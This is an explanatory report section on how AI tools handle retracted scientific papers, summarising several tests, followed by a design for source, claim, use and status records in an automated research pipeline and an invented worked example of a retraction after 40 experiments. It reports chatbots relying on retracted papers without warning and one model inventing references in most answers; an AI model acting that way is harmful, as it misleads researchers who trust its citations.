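Tests in 2025 found that AI tools often relied on retracted papers without a warning. *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, 2026) tested nine free tools with five questions about each of 15 retracted articles. The questions asked for an overview of the topic, relevant articles and a summary of the article, and asked whether a journal had retracted it and why. ChatGPT 5 answered all five correctly for eight articles, and Claude for seven. SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, which are sold as research tools, didn't answer all five correctly for any article. SciSpace also included the retracted article in its topic overview without a warning in eight of the 15 cases.

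The scoring was strict, since calling a paper "controversial" counted as an error. But ten of the 15 papers were the most cited retracted articles on record, which should have made them the easiest to recognise.

*AI misuse of retracted literature* (Yao, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested three chatbots on 93 retracted papers about stem cells. Each question described a retracted paper's conclusion and asked which study had reached it, so a chatbot was right to name the paper but should have warned that it was retracted. ChatGPT-4o based its answer on a retracted paper 74 times and gave no warning in more than a third of those cases. Grok 3 did so 69 times, according to the study's table, and gave no warning in over half. DeepSeek almost never used the retracted papers, but only because it invented a reference in 82 of its 93 answers.

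MIT Technology Review tested research tools on 21 retracted papers in June 2025. According to beSpacific, a blog that quotes the magazine's report, Consensus used 18 of the papers without a warning, Ai2 ScholarQA 17, Perplexity 11 and Elicit five. Some of the companies have since improved their retraction data, and newer models have replaced most of the models in all three tests, so current tools may well do better. Aaron Tay's blog post *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works?* reports that several deep research tools with web access flagged a well-known retracted paper.

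Asking a model without web access whether a paper has been retracted is of little use. Thelwall found that such models often replied that nothing in the title or abstract indicated a retraction, as if they had only checked the text for a notice. In three cases the title began with the word "RETRACTED", and the models then gave the right answer eight times out of nine. This suggests that ordinary software should look up each paper's status and write it at the top of the text before the agent reads it. The scholarly index OpenAlex would be a good source, since it had flagged 392 of the 397 retracted papers it listed from the sample of 400.

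### Records that make correction possible

Once an operator learns that a source is false, the hard part is finding everything that depends on it. The pipeline can do this quickly only if it has kept four linked records from the start.

| Record | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Source | The exact file, its version, its identifier, its web address and the date of retrieval |
| Claim | Each claim the pipeline took from the source, with the passage or table it came from |
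| Use | Every survey entry, search, experiment, training set and report that relied on the claim, and in what way |
| Status | Retractions, corrections, expressions of concern and new versions, with the date of the last check |

The pipeline needs its own copy of the file because the original can change or disappear. ACM, for instance, moves works it removes from its library into an archive the public can't see. But a stored copy doesn't show later corrections or retractions, and Tay names uploaded PDFs of retracted papers as a blind spot of AI tools. So software should check the status of every stored source regularly, perhaps once a week, and again before anyone publishes or acts on a conclusion.

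Preprints need a separate check because authors may withdraw them without involving a journal. *Cutting-edge AI tools revolutionizing scientific research in life sciences* describes a dataset called WithdrarXiv, which lists over 14,000 papers withdrawn from arXiv up to September 2024 with the stated reasons. If the pipeline uses a public dataset, software can compare the stored file with the current one and report any difference. Many false sources will never get a formal notice, so a failed replication or an alarm from the operator's own audit should start the same procedure as a retraction.

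The links between the records should let software trace a claim through several steps, because an AAR may build on another AAR's experiment without citing the paper that inspired it. *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* cites research in which retractions had more effect on papers that cited the retracted work indirectly than on papers that cited it directly.

The operator should mark false sources and keep them on record. If somebody deletes a survey entry, a librarian can find the same paper the next day and add it back. Publishers also sometimes reinstate retracted papers. Oppenlaender's data include 98 reinstatements, and an operator who has kept the records can restore what depended on such a paper.

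### A retraction after 40 experiments

In this invented example, a librarian finds a paper on sycophancy that makes three claims: that a method called staged disagreement halves sycophancy, that preference optimisation makes it worse in small models, and that the paper's own dataset of 5,000 conversations is good training material. All three go into the shared survey, and the AARs run 40 experiments. Then the conference that published the paper retracts it, because the authors cannot produce any record of their experiments.

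The operator first stops new runs from using the survey entry and replaces it with a notice of the retraction and its reason. The reason matters because a retraction over a disputed author list, for example, might not undermine the results. Here, all three claims have lost their support. Software then sorts the 40 experiments by what each one used from the paper.

| What the experiment took from the paper | Experiments | What to do |
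|---|---|---|
| The dataset, as training material | 8 | Rerun with other data and set the trained models aside |
| The method, with other data | 14 | Keep the scores and retest the best two on fresh data |
| Nothing on record | 18 | Keep |

The 14 scores remain valid because the pipeline measured them itself on benchmarks unrelated to the paper. But the best of 14 scores is partly luck, so the top two need another test before anyone relies on them.

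The table leaves out experiments that never took place. The claim about preference optimisation may have kept all five AARs from trying it, so the operator should have them try it, perhaps five times. Together with the eight reruns and two retests, that makes 15 training runs, or seven and a half hours of GPU time at half an hour each. The operator should write down the list before seeing any new results, to avoid the temptation to rerun only the experiments with unwelcome outcomes.

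If the paper had also supplied one of the benchmarks, all 40 total scores would be wrong, but software could recalculate them from the stored benchmark scores without retraining any model. Suppose a method closed 40% and 50% of the gap on two sound benchmarks and 5% on the false one. Removing the false benchmark would raise its total score, the geometric mean, from 22% to 45%. The ranking of the methods may change, and some that the AARs had abandoned may deserve another look.

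The operator should first notify anyone who is about to make a decision based on the results, especially a safety decision, and anyone who has received one of the eight models. It should then notify the teams whose runs used the same survey. If the results are already public, the operator should post a corrected version that names the retracted paper and lists which conclusions changed and which held. It should also notify the platform that hosts the dataset, because other agents can still download it.

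An operator can rehearse this process before a real retraction. In the closed test, the evaluator marks one of the false sources as retracted halfway through a run and checks whether its claim disappears from the survey, the later experiments and the final report. On the live pipeline, a team can pick a stored source at random, treat it as false, and time how long it takes to list everything that depends on it.
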